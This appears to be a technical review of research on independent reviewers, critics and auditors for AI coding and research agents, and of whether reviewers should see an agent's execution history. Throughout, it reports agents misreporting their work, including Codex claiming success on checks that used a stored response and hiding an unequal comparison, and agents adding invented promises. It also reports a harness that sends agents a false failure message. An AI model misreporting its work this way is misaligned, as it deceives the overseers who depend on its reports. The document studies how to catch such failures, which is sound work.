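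After this training, the writer could judge its own proofs quite well. It made 32 separate attempts at each of the 31 problems on the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the attempts it rated highest scored well above the average. The scores came from a verifier that DeepSeek had also used to train the writer, so the two may miss the same errors. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to review its work while that work is in its context. Luo and colleagues' training of terminal agents suggests the same.

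In a larger search, the trained model wrote, checked and revised proofs until one passed all 64 checks or the search reached a limit. Mathematicians gave the best proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students. A model can evidently check its own proofs usefully, but the search didn't include a comparison of checks with and without the history.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the idea of narrative momentum. It describes Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind. A Generator proposes a solution, a Verifier checks it, and a Reviser repairs it, and the cycle repeats until the Verifier approves or the system reaches a limit. The design is based on an observation that a model notices flaws it had overlooked when its final answer is separated from its intermediate reasoning and it gets well-chosen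 instructions.

Feng and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training may reward a model for guessing or bluffing, or a long line of reasoning may act as misleading "supporting" context that makes a wrong solution seem more likely. The second explanation is very similar to the reason Zhan and colleagues give for Aion's final reviewer. Feng and colleagues don't choose between the two, and the observation isn't enough to tell which is right because they changed the instructions along with the context.

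The researchers compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning system that used the same base model. On 30 olympiad-style problems, human graders gave Aletheia 93%, a higher score than Deep Think reached with any amount of computation tested. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the problems and scored 96% on those. It also did better than Deep Think on a harder set of doctoral-level exercises, where it answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those right.

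These results are better than any in Song's experiment, but they compare two whole systems. Aletheia can revise its solutions and decline to answer, and both abilities could raise its score even if hiding the reasoning did not help. Declining is also useful in itself, because an agent that reports it has no proof makes no false claim of completion. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if those answers were more reliable.

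Aletheia's verifier still lets errors through. InfoQ (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that even with the verifier, the system remains "more prone to errors than human experts". Separate checking has nevertheless become common in this field. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), a system called Danus has an independent verifier review each intermediate claim before it enters a store of facts that parallel workers share. That verifier is another language model, so its approval gives weaker assurance than a formal proof checker, which accepts a step only if it follows from exact rules.

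### Would the results carry over to a run that lasts hours?

For short artifacts, the evidence suggests that separating the check from the draft can help, particularly when the model hasn't learned to judge its own work. For Opus 4.6, any gain over one self-review was too small or too variable for Song to establish. That result is of little use for judging narrative momentum in long runs, because the experiment used a short history, or possibly none. A bias that grows as progress reports accumulate would have had little chance to appear.

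Song's reviewers could read the whole artifact, which was about 5,000 tokens or less, but an agent that works for hours may leave hundreds of files. The reviewer must then choose which files to open and which programs to run. Seeing the session's history could lead the reviewer to look in the wrong places, or help it find an important file it would otherwise miss.

Finding errors is also a different job from deciding whether a task is done. If a reviewer has a 27.1% chance of finding each planted error, and the chances are independent, it finds at least one of five errors about 79% of the time:

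1 − (1 − 0.271)⁵ ≈ 0.79

A reviewer that misses most errors can still reliably reject work that contains many, because finding one is enough to send the work back. But if only one error remains after hours of testing and repair, the chance of rejection falls to 27%.

Song's fresh reviewer also reported about three findings per artifact that matched no planted error. If it did the same with finished work, an agent that couldn't stop until the reviewer found nothing would rarely stop and would spend its time on problems that may not exist. Measuring this requires artifacts without errors, and all 30 of Song's contained planted ones.

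## Does independent review help agents complete more tasks, and does the reviewer need the history?

Song's experiment counted errors in short documents, but someone who hands a task to an agent mostly wants to know whether it gets done. Zhang and colleagues measured how many more tasks agents complete when the harness adds a check. Four of the 17 designs they compared use a separate reviewer, called a critic. In two of those four, the critic also reads the execution history, so the study comes close to a direct test of context-free review.

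### What did the study compare?

Two of the designs instruct the agent at the start to run its work before finishing, because re-reading it isn't enough. Three others send reminders after the agent has edited files. Luo and colleagues found that almost every agent checks its work at some point before finishing, but rarely as it goes. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, a recognizable check followed only 6% to 14% of editing steps before the next edit or the end of the run.

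In eight designs, the agent checks its own work at a completion gate. The last four use the critic, which starts in a fresh context and may test the work but not change it. If the critic objects, the agent gets the critic's findings and one chance to revise. The harness then accepts the next version without another review, so a run can still end with a defect that the critic found.

Seven coding models worked under each design on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Verified, three times per task. The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus. Without an added check, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of design added, and the cost of a run as a multiple of the cost without a check.

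| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost on Terminal-Bench | Cost on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 for the most expensive type | 1.48–1.56 for the most expensive type |
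| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

All four critic designs helped on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, the best critic was only slightly more accurate than the best gate (+6.6 against +6.2 points), but it cost about a third less. Part of the saving arises because the critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, is cheaper than six of the seven models it reviewed. Its output costs $1.19 per million tokens, compared with $5.37 for Qwen3.7-Max. Using the agent's own model as the critic would often cost more. The critic's work costs money on SWE-bench too, so a cost ratio of 1.00 probably means that the agents' own work happened to be slightly cheaper in those runs.

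Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as a playable game, a spreadsheet and an animated poster. Raters from a company data team compared artifacts made with the added check to artifacts made without it, and they didn't know which was which. The *net preference* is the share of comparisons the checked version won minus the share it lost. It was −3.2 points for an initial instruction, −3.2 for reminders and +2.7 for a completion gate. The critic designs scored between +13.2 and +23.8.

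### Why does a bluff work better than a request to check?

In the completion gate with the largest gains, the harness tells the agent that "an automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete" when the agent tries to finish or has used 80% of its time. No such pass has taken place, and the harness sends the message whether the work is right or wrong.

This bluff added 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench. A gate with a polite request for the agent to re-read its changes and look for mistakes added 0.7 and 0.5 points. After the polite request, agents typically took 4 to 6 more steps on Terminal-Bench. After a version of the bluff without the time trigger, they took 12 to 19 more steps and changed files in at least 86% of cases.

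Agents kept their whole history in context under both gates, so the history can't explain the difference in results. An agent can evidently find some of its own errors in a context full of progress reports, as long as the harness doesn't let the agent decide whether the task is done. This counts against a strong version of narrative momentum, in which the history stops the agent from seeing what is wrong, but not against a weaker version, in which the history makes the agent too ready to accept that it has finished.

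The extra work is expensive and can also do damage. On a task called git-multibranch, the agent had to set up a server that publishes a different web page from each of a project's two branches. After another type of gate prompted Kimi-K2.7-Code to run its work again, the model pushed test text to both branches, left it there and failed. In the comparison run without a gate, it also changed the pages while testing but restored them before finishing.

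A gate also can't help an agent that never tries to finish. Without a trigger at 80% of the time limit, Kimi-K2.7-Code reached the bluffing gate in only 52% of its Terminal-Bench runs, which may be why adding the trigger raised the average gain.

### How does the critic decide what to test?

Zhang and colleagues gave the critic one of two strategies. In *task-first* review, the critic derives its checklist from the task alone. It weights each requirement from 1 to 3 and looks for ways a seemingly correct solution could be wrong.

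In *claim-guided* review, the critic also builds its checklist from what the agent did and believed. It goes through the changes one by one, identifying the assumptions behind each and what it could break, and then looks for requirements that no change addresses. Wherever the agent asserts success, skips a check or settles an ambiguity by choosing an interpretation, the critic adds an item to its list and tries to prove the agent wrong. The critic uses the agent's account to decide where to look, but its instructions say never to treat that account as evidence.

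The remaining instructions are the same for both. The critic must run the real program, work out the expected answer independently, and approve only what a test has shown to work. It may write temporary test files, but only outside the workspace.

Each strategy has a context-free version, where the critic receives the task and the agent's changes, and a version where it also receives the agent's reasoning, messages and actions. The context-free critic can still read some of the agent's claims in comments and commit messages.

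### Does the history make the critic better?

The next table compares the two versions of each review. The values are percentage points gained on the coding benchmarks and net preference on VisualBench, where the critic always used the claim-guided strategy.

| Benchmark | Review | Critic sees the task and changes | Critic also sees the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Claim-guided | +5.9 | +8.4 |
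| Terminal-Bench | Task-first | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Claim-guided | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Task-first | +6.6 | +3.9 |
| VisualBench | Without required viewing | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| VisualBench | With required viewing | +23.8 | +21.6 |

The history seems to help on Terminal-Bench, but the first row exaggerates its effect. The claim-guided critic without the history had a baseline of 56.8%, while all the other designs had a baseline of 55.1%. Measured as gains over these baselines, the claim-guided critics differ by 2.5 points, but their final accuracies differ by only 0.8 points (62.7% without the history and 63.5% with it). In task-first review, the history raised final accuracy from 62.0% to 64.6%. On SWE-bench, it raised accuracy by 1.0 point in claim-guided review and lowered it by 2.6 points in task-first review. These four differences in accuracy average less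 than half a point.

Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Each Terminal-Bench average comes from roughly 580 runs. If the runs were independent, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 3 points, compared with about 2.5 points for SWE-bench. The gains from having a critic are two to three times as large on Terminal-Bench and appear in all four designs, so they are much more convincing than any effect of the history.

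The direction of the differences may still depend on the type of task. A terminal task can involve running services or installed programs, which a list of changed files doesn't show, so the critic could use the history to find where to look. In a SWE-bench repair, the changed code is the whole deliverable, and the history made task-first review less accurate for six of the seven coding models. Most of these differences are only one to five runs per model, though, and claim-guided review shows no such pattern.

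On VisualBench, giving the critic the history lowered the net preference by 8.0 points when the critic didn't have to look at the artifact. When the critic had to open the artifact, take screenshots and try the controls, the gap shrank to 2.2 points. Perhaps a critic with a long session to read relied on the text instead of looking at the artifact, and requiring it to look corrected this.

One model, Qwen3.8-Max, inflates all the VisualBench averages, with net preferences between +71 and +92. The other six models average about +11 and +13 with critics that saw only the task and changes, and about +4 and +10 with critics that also had the history. For these six, the history still looks unhelpful, but the benefit of review is roughly half the overall average.

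Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default, partly because the history raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the coding benchmarks. But the critic is only a small part of the total cost. Four critics together cost about $0.14 per Terminal-Bench run, so the history probably adds one or two cents for one critic. At these prices, cost is a weak reason to withhold the history, and the visual results are a better one.

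The comparison doesn't fully test narrative momentum, because the critic didn't write the history and was told not to believe the agent's reasoning or its reports that commands had passed. A reviewer without that warning might trust the agent's account more. The study does suggest that a sceptical fresh reviewer does about as well with the history of a coding task as without it.

### What did the critic catch?

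In a task called regex-log, the agent has to write a regular expression, or text-search pattern, that finds the dates in log lines that also contain an IP address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that matched an address followed by a date. In the run without a critic, all 39 of its final tests passed, and it declared the task done. The official grader failed it because the pattern missed lines in which the date comes first.

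In another run, the same model again tested its pattern and reported success. A task-first critic that had only the task and the changes then tried this line:

`logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1`

The pattern returned nothing, although the line contains both a valid date and a valid address. The critic reported that seven of its eight requirements were met and explained why the eighth wasn't. The agent's first correction also failed on this line. After more debugging, the agent wrote a pattern that passed. It first checks whether the line contains an address anywhere, then looks for the date.

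The agent's tests could not reveal the error because they were based on the agent's own assumption about the order. The task doesn't specify that the address comes first, so a critic that builds its tests from the task has no particular reason to assume it.

However, a third run shows that MiniMax-M2.5 could also find the mistake with its history in context. The harness used the bluffing gate, and after the false rejection the agent ran 26 more tests, which all passed. It then tried a line with the date first, saw the pattern fail and repaired it. The critic's advantage in this example was that it supplied the failing line, whereas with the gate, the agent had to find one itself.

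Qwen3.7-Max made a less obvious error when it had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python. Its version passed the comparisons it ran against the original. The critic, which had the history this time, tried a transaction that pushed an account balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, but the COBOL program stores the balance in a field without a sign, so the Python record was one character too long. The agent reproduced the difference, fixed the number format and passed.

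An agent may run out of time to fix a defect that the critic finds. GLM-5.2 had to write a program that runs several jobs at once and cleans up properly when someone cancels them. The critic confirmed that the cleanup didn't finish, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent finished fixing it.

### Do more rounds or more critics help?

Zhang and colleagues tested both on Terminal-Bench, with claim-guided critics that received the task and changes. The costs include the agent's work.

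| Critics | Maximum rounds | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| 1 | 2 | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| 1 | 4 | 66.1% | $0.77 |

A second round added 2.9 points, and allowing up to four rounds added only half a point more. The second round also lets the critic check the agent's repair. The effect varied between models. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5% to 70.2%, while Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7% to 58.3%.

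In later rounds, the critic also receives its previous checklist and feedback. This preserves useful knowledge about earlier faults, but makes the review less fresh than the first. The critic is told to derive the requirements from the task again before comparing the new list with the old one. It must then repeat the tests that failed and check whether the repair has broken anything that worked before.

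When there are several critics, each starts in a separate context and doesn't see what the others found. If any critic objects, the agent gets the work back with all the objections together. This is cheaper than several rounds of review because the agent revises its work once instead of after every review. Critic use cost about $0.14 with either four critics or four rounds, but the agent cost $0.48 with four critics and $0.63 with four rounds.

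Four copies of the same model with the same instructions seem to have caught more errors than a single copy did. If so, a single critic misses by chance some errors that the model is able to find. The differences are again close to the standard error, and all the larger settings are compared with the same single-review result. That result doesn't seem unusually low, since the task-first critic with the same information reached 62.0%.

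### Does a fresh context explain the gain?

The critic differs from the self-checking agent in several ways besides its context. It is a different model from all seven agents, and its instructions are much longer than the few sentences the completion gates send, with a weighted checklist and strict rules about evidence. The study doesn't include a critic that uses the agent's own model or a self-checking agent that gets the critic's instructions, either of which would help separate these causes.

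The results for Qwen3.7-Max are slight evidence that a critic can be useful even when it comes from the same family as the model it reviews. Qwen3.7-Max shares a family with the critic, and it gained 10.7 to 19.0 points from independent review on Terminal-Bench, more than any other model. On SWE-bench, its score changed by only −1.1 to +4.6 points.

The average SWE-bench gains depend heavily on Kimi-K2.7-Code, which improved by 13.8 to 20.7 points. Without that model, the average gains from the four critic designs would be about 1.9 to 4.8 points. Results for single models are also unstable. On Terminal-Bench, most of the reported changes are multiples of about 1.2 points, which is consistent with 84 runs per model and design. If so, a gain of 3.6 points means three more successful runs.

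Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks partly by how well models did on them without added checks. They selected 31 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, choosing ones that some models usually solved, sometimes solved or usually failed. For SWE-bench, they started with 30 tasks of varying difficulty and adjusted the set to leave room for improvement. This makes changes easier to detect, but the size of the gains may differ on ordinary work. If they used the same runs to select tasks and as the baseline, some apparent gains could also come from tasks on which the agents had been unlucky. The near-zero gains from the weakest designs suggest that this effect is small.

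### What happens when an auditor checks every step?

In *LongHorizon-Harness*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the history away from the working agent as well as the reviewer. A *manager* keeps a list of requirements, artifacts and known facts, but cannot access the computer where the work is done. It writes a contract for one subtask at a time. An *executor* starts in a fresh context, carries out the contract and writes a short report. The harness then discards the rest of the executor's history.

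An *auditor*, which also starts fresh, inspects the result with read-only tools. It receives the original task, the manager's list, the contract and the executor's report, but not the executor's actions or reasoning. It may use the report to find the right files or windows, but it must base its verdict on what it sees there. The manager can mark a requirement as complete only if the auditor's evidence supports it. If the harness detects that the auditor has changed the work, the auditor's report can't count towards completion.

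This auditor is less isolated than a context-free reviewer because it reads the executor's claim of success. It receives the part of the history that helps a reviewer find things, but not the long account of how the agent reached its result.

In one case, the executor had to document a fault in a data-processing program with screenshots of several views. It labeled one screenshot as the timeline view, but the image showed a different view. The auditor noticed the mismatch, and the manager assigned a new subtask to capture the timeline. A reviewer that only checked whether the file existed would have accepted the mislabeled screenshot.

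Ma and colleagues compared the harness with ordinary runs of the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Success without the harness | Success with it | Tokens, relative to runs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks that combine a desktop and a command line | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, 108 desktop tasks | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times (output only) |

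The auditor used between 19% and 38% of the tokens. All three roles used the same model, so the gains don't come from a second model that knows more. The Terminal-Bench gain can't come from more computing either, because the harness used fewer tokens there. But on OSWorld 2.0, the harness also gave the agent a command line, while the ordinary runs could use only the desktop.

The comparison doesn't show how much the auditor contributed, because the harness also splits the task into smaller parts, gives the executor a fresh context each time and allows up to 25 rounds. Ma and colleagues didn't test a version without the auditor, or one in which the auditor could read the full history. The results fit the idea that a long history harms the executor's work, but better planning could also have produced them.

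The harness also lost some tasks that the ordinary agent had completed. On 34 OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, full successes rose from 7 to 12, as the harness gained eight tasks and lost three, two of which dropped from a full score to zero. On Terminal-Bench, success rose from 59% to 89% in system administration, where an auditor can check whether a program or service works, but fell from 92% to 75% in mathematics. The categories are small, and the mathematics figures come from only 12 runs each. Ma and colleagues warn that if the manager misunderstands the task's requirements, the result can be a "confidently verified wrong answer".

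### Does review against the original request add much?

*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (Joshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work. A planner assigns tasks to workers and can revise the plan, but the reviewer judges the result by the user's original request. The reviewer can then submit the work or ask for a specific repair.

While preparing the harness, Joshi and colleagues let a setup agent examine trial runs and improve the instructions for each role. The reviewer for clinical questions started with a general instruction to check accuracy and coverage. The revised instruction told it to derive the key facts again from the original conversation, so that it wouldn't just adopt the planner's interpretation. The researchers didn't measure the effect of this change separately.

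On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harness passed 83 of the 89 tasks at $2.17 each. Follow-up repairs can't explain much of that score, because 87 of the 89 runs had only one worker task. The reviewer could also edit files in the workspace, so it may have made some repairs itself. In a direct comparison on nine of the tasks, the model passed all nine with or without the harness, so there was no room for the harness to improve the score.

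A comparison on 53 questions from HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations graded by physician-written criteria, gave a mixed result. With Claude Fable 5 as the main worker model, the harness raised the average score by 19.89 points, from 52.94 to 72.83, but five questions accounted for 12.83 of those points. The median change was −1.46 points, so the typical answer scored slightly lower.

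The scoring penalizes long answers, which explains part of the contrast. Before that penalty, the harness earned more points on 17 questions, fewer on 4 and the same on 32. After the penalty, it scored higher on 20 and lower on 33. The average cost of an answer rose from $0.29 to $2.13. With Claude Opus as the worker, the average score fell by 1.06 points.

The HealthBench reviewer starts as a copy of the planner's session, so this is also not a test of an empty context. The reviewer already knows how the planner understood the question, and although it did not write the answer, it may share the assumptions behind the assignment. As with LongHorizon-Harness, the comparison covers the complete system, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they would need controlled experiments to isolate the reviewer's contribution.

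In two individual cases, the reviewer found errors that the worker had missed. In query-optimize, the worker had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. The new query returned the same 500 rows as the original when printed, but the reviewer also compared the data types and found that two columns contained text instead of integers. It asked only for two small conversions, and the repaired query passed. In another task, the worker had to read text from the instructions for a 3D printer. The reviewer redrew the printer's path from the original file and found that one capital Z in the worker's answer should have been lowercase.

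In a third case, the review caused the problem. The worker had left the desktop of a Windows virtual machine in working order, but keyboard and restart tests during the review disturbed it, and the harness had to assign a repair. The repair worker made the screen match the reference image again, and the official checks passed, even though the worker reported that the interface was still stuck.

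## What can a reviewer not learn from the artifacts alone?

On average, the critics that Zhang and colleagues tested did about as well on coding tasks without the execution history as with it. But some requirements concern how the agent worked, what the user said along the way, or what happened afterwards, and the finished files may contain no evidence of these.

### What is missing from the files?

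A report can describe a check that never happened, or one that was weaker than the reader assumes. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex speed up a program that calls an outside service, then verify the result, including the live connection. All four checks passed, and Codex reported success. In a second run, with a tool for reviewing the evidence, Codex found that the program had answered the checks with a stored response and made no live request. A reviewer could see from the code that this was possible, but only the execution record showed that it had happened.

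A forbidden step can be just as hard to detect from the artifacts. In Mohammadi (2026), *trajectory-judge*, a simulated support agent must check whether a customer is eligible before issuing a refund, but the payment system doesn't enforce this rule. If the agent skips the check and the customer is owed the full price, the refund and the reply are the same as in a correct run.

Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs and had a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, judge them. When the model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions explain part of the gain, because the model did less well when it saw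 every step but had to judge only the reply. Even when checking each step, it caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply.

The files also don't show which options the agent tried and rejected. Suppose an agent finds that the obvious software library crashes on the user's computer, so it writes a slower replacement. A reviewer that sees only the replacement may send the work back with advice to use the library.

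Discarded attempts can also change what a result means. If an agent tries 20 useless methods, and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report on the winning method alone would leave out the other 19 attempts. In another of Sun and colleagues' cases, Codex compared two ways of training a classifier. It trained the first once and tried 167 settings of the second, then recommended the second as better without mentioning that the comparison was unequal.

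*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether language models could detect four such faults in research by AI systems. Their accuracy was close to chance with the resulting paper alone, and significantly higher for all four faults with logs and code. Some of that gain may come from the code, which a context-free reviewer would also have. But a reviewer needs the logs to compare the reported findings with all the experiments the system ran.

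Users also change or clarify a task as it goes on. In one Codex case, the plan was to find the best setting for a classifier, but it didn't specify whether accuracy or recall mattered more. Codex asked, and the user chose accuracy. The more accurate setting was right 80% of the time but found only a third of the cases it was meant to detect. The other setting was right 70% of the time and found all of them. A reviewer that had only the plan might reasonably reject the user's choice. The harness should give the reviewer all of the user's messages and the agent's questions, because an answer such as "yes, do that" is unclear without the question.

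Finally, the artifacts may not show whether the work had its intended effect. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that emails a presentation to exactly the group the user named. The group includes an address outside the company. Neither the presentation nor the agent's messages show this, so a reviewer has to look up the group's members in the mail system.

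### Can an independent judge tell whether the work succeeded?

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi tested what happens when the evidence of success is outside both the files and the history. Their agent repeatedly edited a website to get more people to sign up. A program simulated a fixed group of visitors, whose decisions depended on the sign-up button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent had no access to this program or its formula.

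In each cycle, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. The harness kept accepted changes and undid rejected ones. The researchers compared three evaluators:

- The agent's own report. The harness accepted any real edit for which the agent gave a reason.
- A separate, stronger model. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence and warned that decorative edits can reduce sign-ups.
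- The measured outcome. The harness accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

A second task had the same evaluators but visible requirements. The website needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Anyone could check these requirements by reading the files.

The *mirage rate* is the share of accepted changes that brought no measured improvement:

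mirage rate = accepted changes with no gain or a loss / all accepted changes

| Evaluator | Mirage rate, hidden metric | Mirage rate, visible requirements | Final sign-ups, hidden metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 0.56 | 0.50 | 76.7 |
| Separate judge | 0.44 | 0.00 | 86.7 |
| Measured outcome | 0 by definition | 0 by definition | 113.0 |

In one run that used the agent's own report as the evaluator, the agent described all six changes as improvements. The first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer testimonial, looked like ordinary marketing improvements but lowered sign-ups to 91.

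The separate judge was equally independent of the agent in both tasks. It made no mistakes when the files showed whether the work met the requirements, but it often failed when success depended on the hidden formula. For example, it accepted a redesigned page as "clean", and sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements, so stricter instructions wouldn't have solved the problem. The agent's full history wouldn't have helped either, because it didn't contain the sign-up figures the judge needed.

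Visible evidence also doesn't help if nobody checks it. The agent's own report did badly on both tasks because the harness accepted whatever the agent claimed. However, this result doesn't measure careful self-review, since the harness never prompted the agent to compare its finished work with the requirements.

These results come from only three repetitions of six cycles for each evaluator and task. On the hidden metric, the judge's rate of 0.44 means four of the nine changes it accepted were bad, so one different verdict would have moved the rate noticeably. The rate also depends on the simulator's formula, which the researchers chose. They also redefined the mirage rate, which in their draft plan counted only changes with exactly no effect. Under that definition, all three evaluators score zero on the hidden-metric task, because every bad change they accepted there did harm. Including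 harmful changes makes sense, and the researchers disclose the redefinition, but it is another reason to treat the study as a pilot.

Measuring the outcome can also mislead a reviewer. Sign-ups rose when the agent removed the email confirmation step, but the judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, and the website's owner may agree with that decision. Real sign-ups also take time to arrive and vary by chance, so a reviewer at the end of a run may have to answer "cannot tell".

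### How can a fresh reviewer use the execution record?

Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for research and data analysis, has a reviewer that checks whether Claude's claims match what ran. It re-reads the execution record as well as the saved artifacts, along with Claude's recent responses and the plan the user approved. Anthropic calls the record of an artifact its *provenance*, which includes the code, conversation and software environment that produced each version.

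According to Anthropic's documentation, the reviewer can notice when Claude reports a computed result without having run anything, gives a number that contradicts its source file, or skips a planned step. Each finding shows the claim and the evidence, with a link to the relevant part of the transcript. Claude must then correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply. The reviewer runs after responses and periodically during long work, not only at the end.

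This reviewer doesn't rerun analyses or judge whether the method was right for the research question. A faulty program could therefore pass if it produced the reported number, though a context-free reviewer that tests the program might catch the fault. Anthropic says the reviewer reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, and tells users to verify results before relying on them.

Sun and colleagues address a different problem, finding the important evidence in a long record. Their system, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, uses an ordinary program to divide a history into pieces. Each tool call and its result form one piece, and each paragraph the agent wrote forms another. The program then groups the pieces by user request, so that a reviewer can compare what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it reported.

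Eight models were given 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the developer objected to something the agent had done. The models had to name the decision that needed the user's attention and cite the evidence. On average, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 50.5% of sessions with the original history and 56.4% with the graph. All eight models improved, but even with the graph they cited no correct evidence in about 44% of sessions on average.

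Models can receive all the relevant evidence and still misjudge it. This happened in every failure the researchers examined from three models that used the graph. Some models also raised many false alarms. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 84% of the sessions with nothing the user needed to know, even with the graph. With the graph, GLM-5.3's false-alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%, and the share of real problems it detected rose from 46% to 54%.

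The Codex cases suggest a practical use, but they are weak evidence about fresh review. There were only five tasks, each done once with the review tool and once without it, and Codex reviewed its own work with its history in context. With the tool, it disclosed the problem in all five. In one case, a new training set appeared to raise a classifier's accuracy by 3.33 percentage points. Codex traced the extra examples and found that 8 of the 80 were altered copies of the classifier's test data, so it kept the original version.

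### Can a harness separate the evidence from the agent's account?

An execution history mixes records of what happened, such as raw tool output, with the agent's comments on them. Suppose an agent runs its login tests and the test program prints "12 passed, 3 skipped". The agent then writes, "Login works in all cases." A reviewer that reads only the test output would probably ask about the three skipped tests.

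The harness can keep the two apart because it handles every tool call itself. It could prepare a record for the reviewer like this:

```
for each event in the run:
    user message             -> pass on
    agent question to user   -> pass on with the answer
    tool call and its output -> pass on, with the time and file version
    agent reasoning          -> withhold
    agent summary or claim   -> withhold
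```

A program should withhold the agent's claims from the reviewer, because an instruction to ignore them still leaves them in the reviewer's context. Setia and colleagues withheld the history from one of their judges in this way. The agent also mustn't be able to edit the record afterwards. Google Research's *Science One Framework*, a system for automated research, keeps its raw evaluation results in a read-only record. It links each factual claim in a paper to a file, and a separate verifier checks the claim against that file. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for grading agents, uses only observable traces, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

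Most of the models in Advani's study judged better without the agent's closing message, which gives some support for removing the agent's commentary. But they could still read the rest of the conversation, so the study tests only a small part of what a context-free review removes.

The separation is also imperfect. An agent can run a command that only prints "All tests passed", and the message will appear as tool output, so the reviewer needs to see the command along with its result. An agent can also run only the tests it expects to pass, which makes the record misleading even though every line in it is true.

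An agent's commentary can also be useful, because the agent may admit in its reasoning that it is about to skip a check. Mohammadi cites research by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read an agent's reasoning could far outperform monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. A harness could pass such admissions to the reviewer and withhold assurances of success. Aion similarly lets its reviewer use a summary of the run to find open problems but not to establish that the task is done. However, something would have to decide which remarks are admissions, and it could make mistakes.

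### Does the record bring the bias back?

The experiment by Setia and colleagues shows that the record of a run can be both valuable and dangerous. They had the same judge model review an agent's run in one of three ways: reading the history, inspecting the final state of the computer or website with read-only tools, or doing both. The judge had to decide whether the agent had caused harm rather than whether the task was done, but the problem of missing evidence is similar.

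One judge saw only each run's history, and another inspected only its final state. Both gave verdicts on 127 runs with real harm, and both caught the harm in 66 of them. Only the final-state judge caught it in another 33, and only the history judge caught it in 10. In most of those 10, the agent had complied with a harmful instruction but left nothing changed. Together, the judges caught the harm in 86% of the runs, compared with 78% for the final-state judge alone and 60% for the history judge alone.

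The judge with both views did worse than this combination and missed more harm than the judge that saw only the final state. On one set of 150 desktop tasks, it averaged 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the judge without the history. It may have relied on the account instead of investigating. Zhang and colleagues' critics that saw the history may have done the same on visual tasks.

This suggests using two reviewers, one with the artifacts and one with the record, and reopening the work if either finds a problem. This combination raises more false alarms. On 86 harmless desktop runs, the history judge wrongly reported harm in 6 and the final-state judge in 14, so the combination would have been wrong in between 14 and 20.

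A harness can limit both the cost and the bias by giving a reviewer the record only for requirements that the artifacts can't settle.

| Type of requirement | Example | Evidence the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A visible property of the result | The sign-up form has exactly three steps | The task and the artifact |
| Correct behaviour | A program finds every date in a log | The task, the program and a way to run it |
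| A computation really ran | A reported accuracy comes from an actual test | The command, its raw output and the version of the files it used |
| The agent followed a procedure | It checked eligibility before issuing a refund | A complete record of its actions, in order |
| A fair comparison | One training method is better than another | The results and settings of all attempts, including discarded ones |
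| A justified choice | The agent avoided a library that crashes | The failed attempt and its error message |
| Agreement with the user | Accuracy matters more than recall | All the user's messages and the questions they answer |
| An effect in the world | More people sign up | A measurement from outside the agent's control, taken after the change |

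## What errors does a fresh reviewer make?

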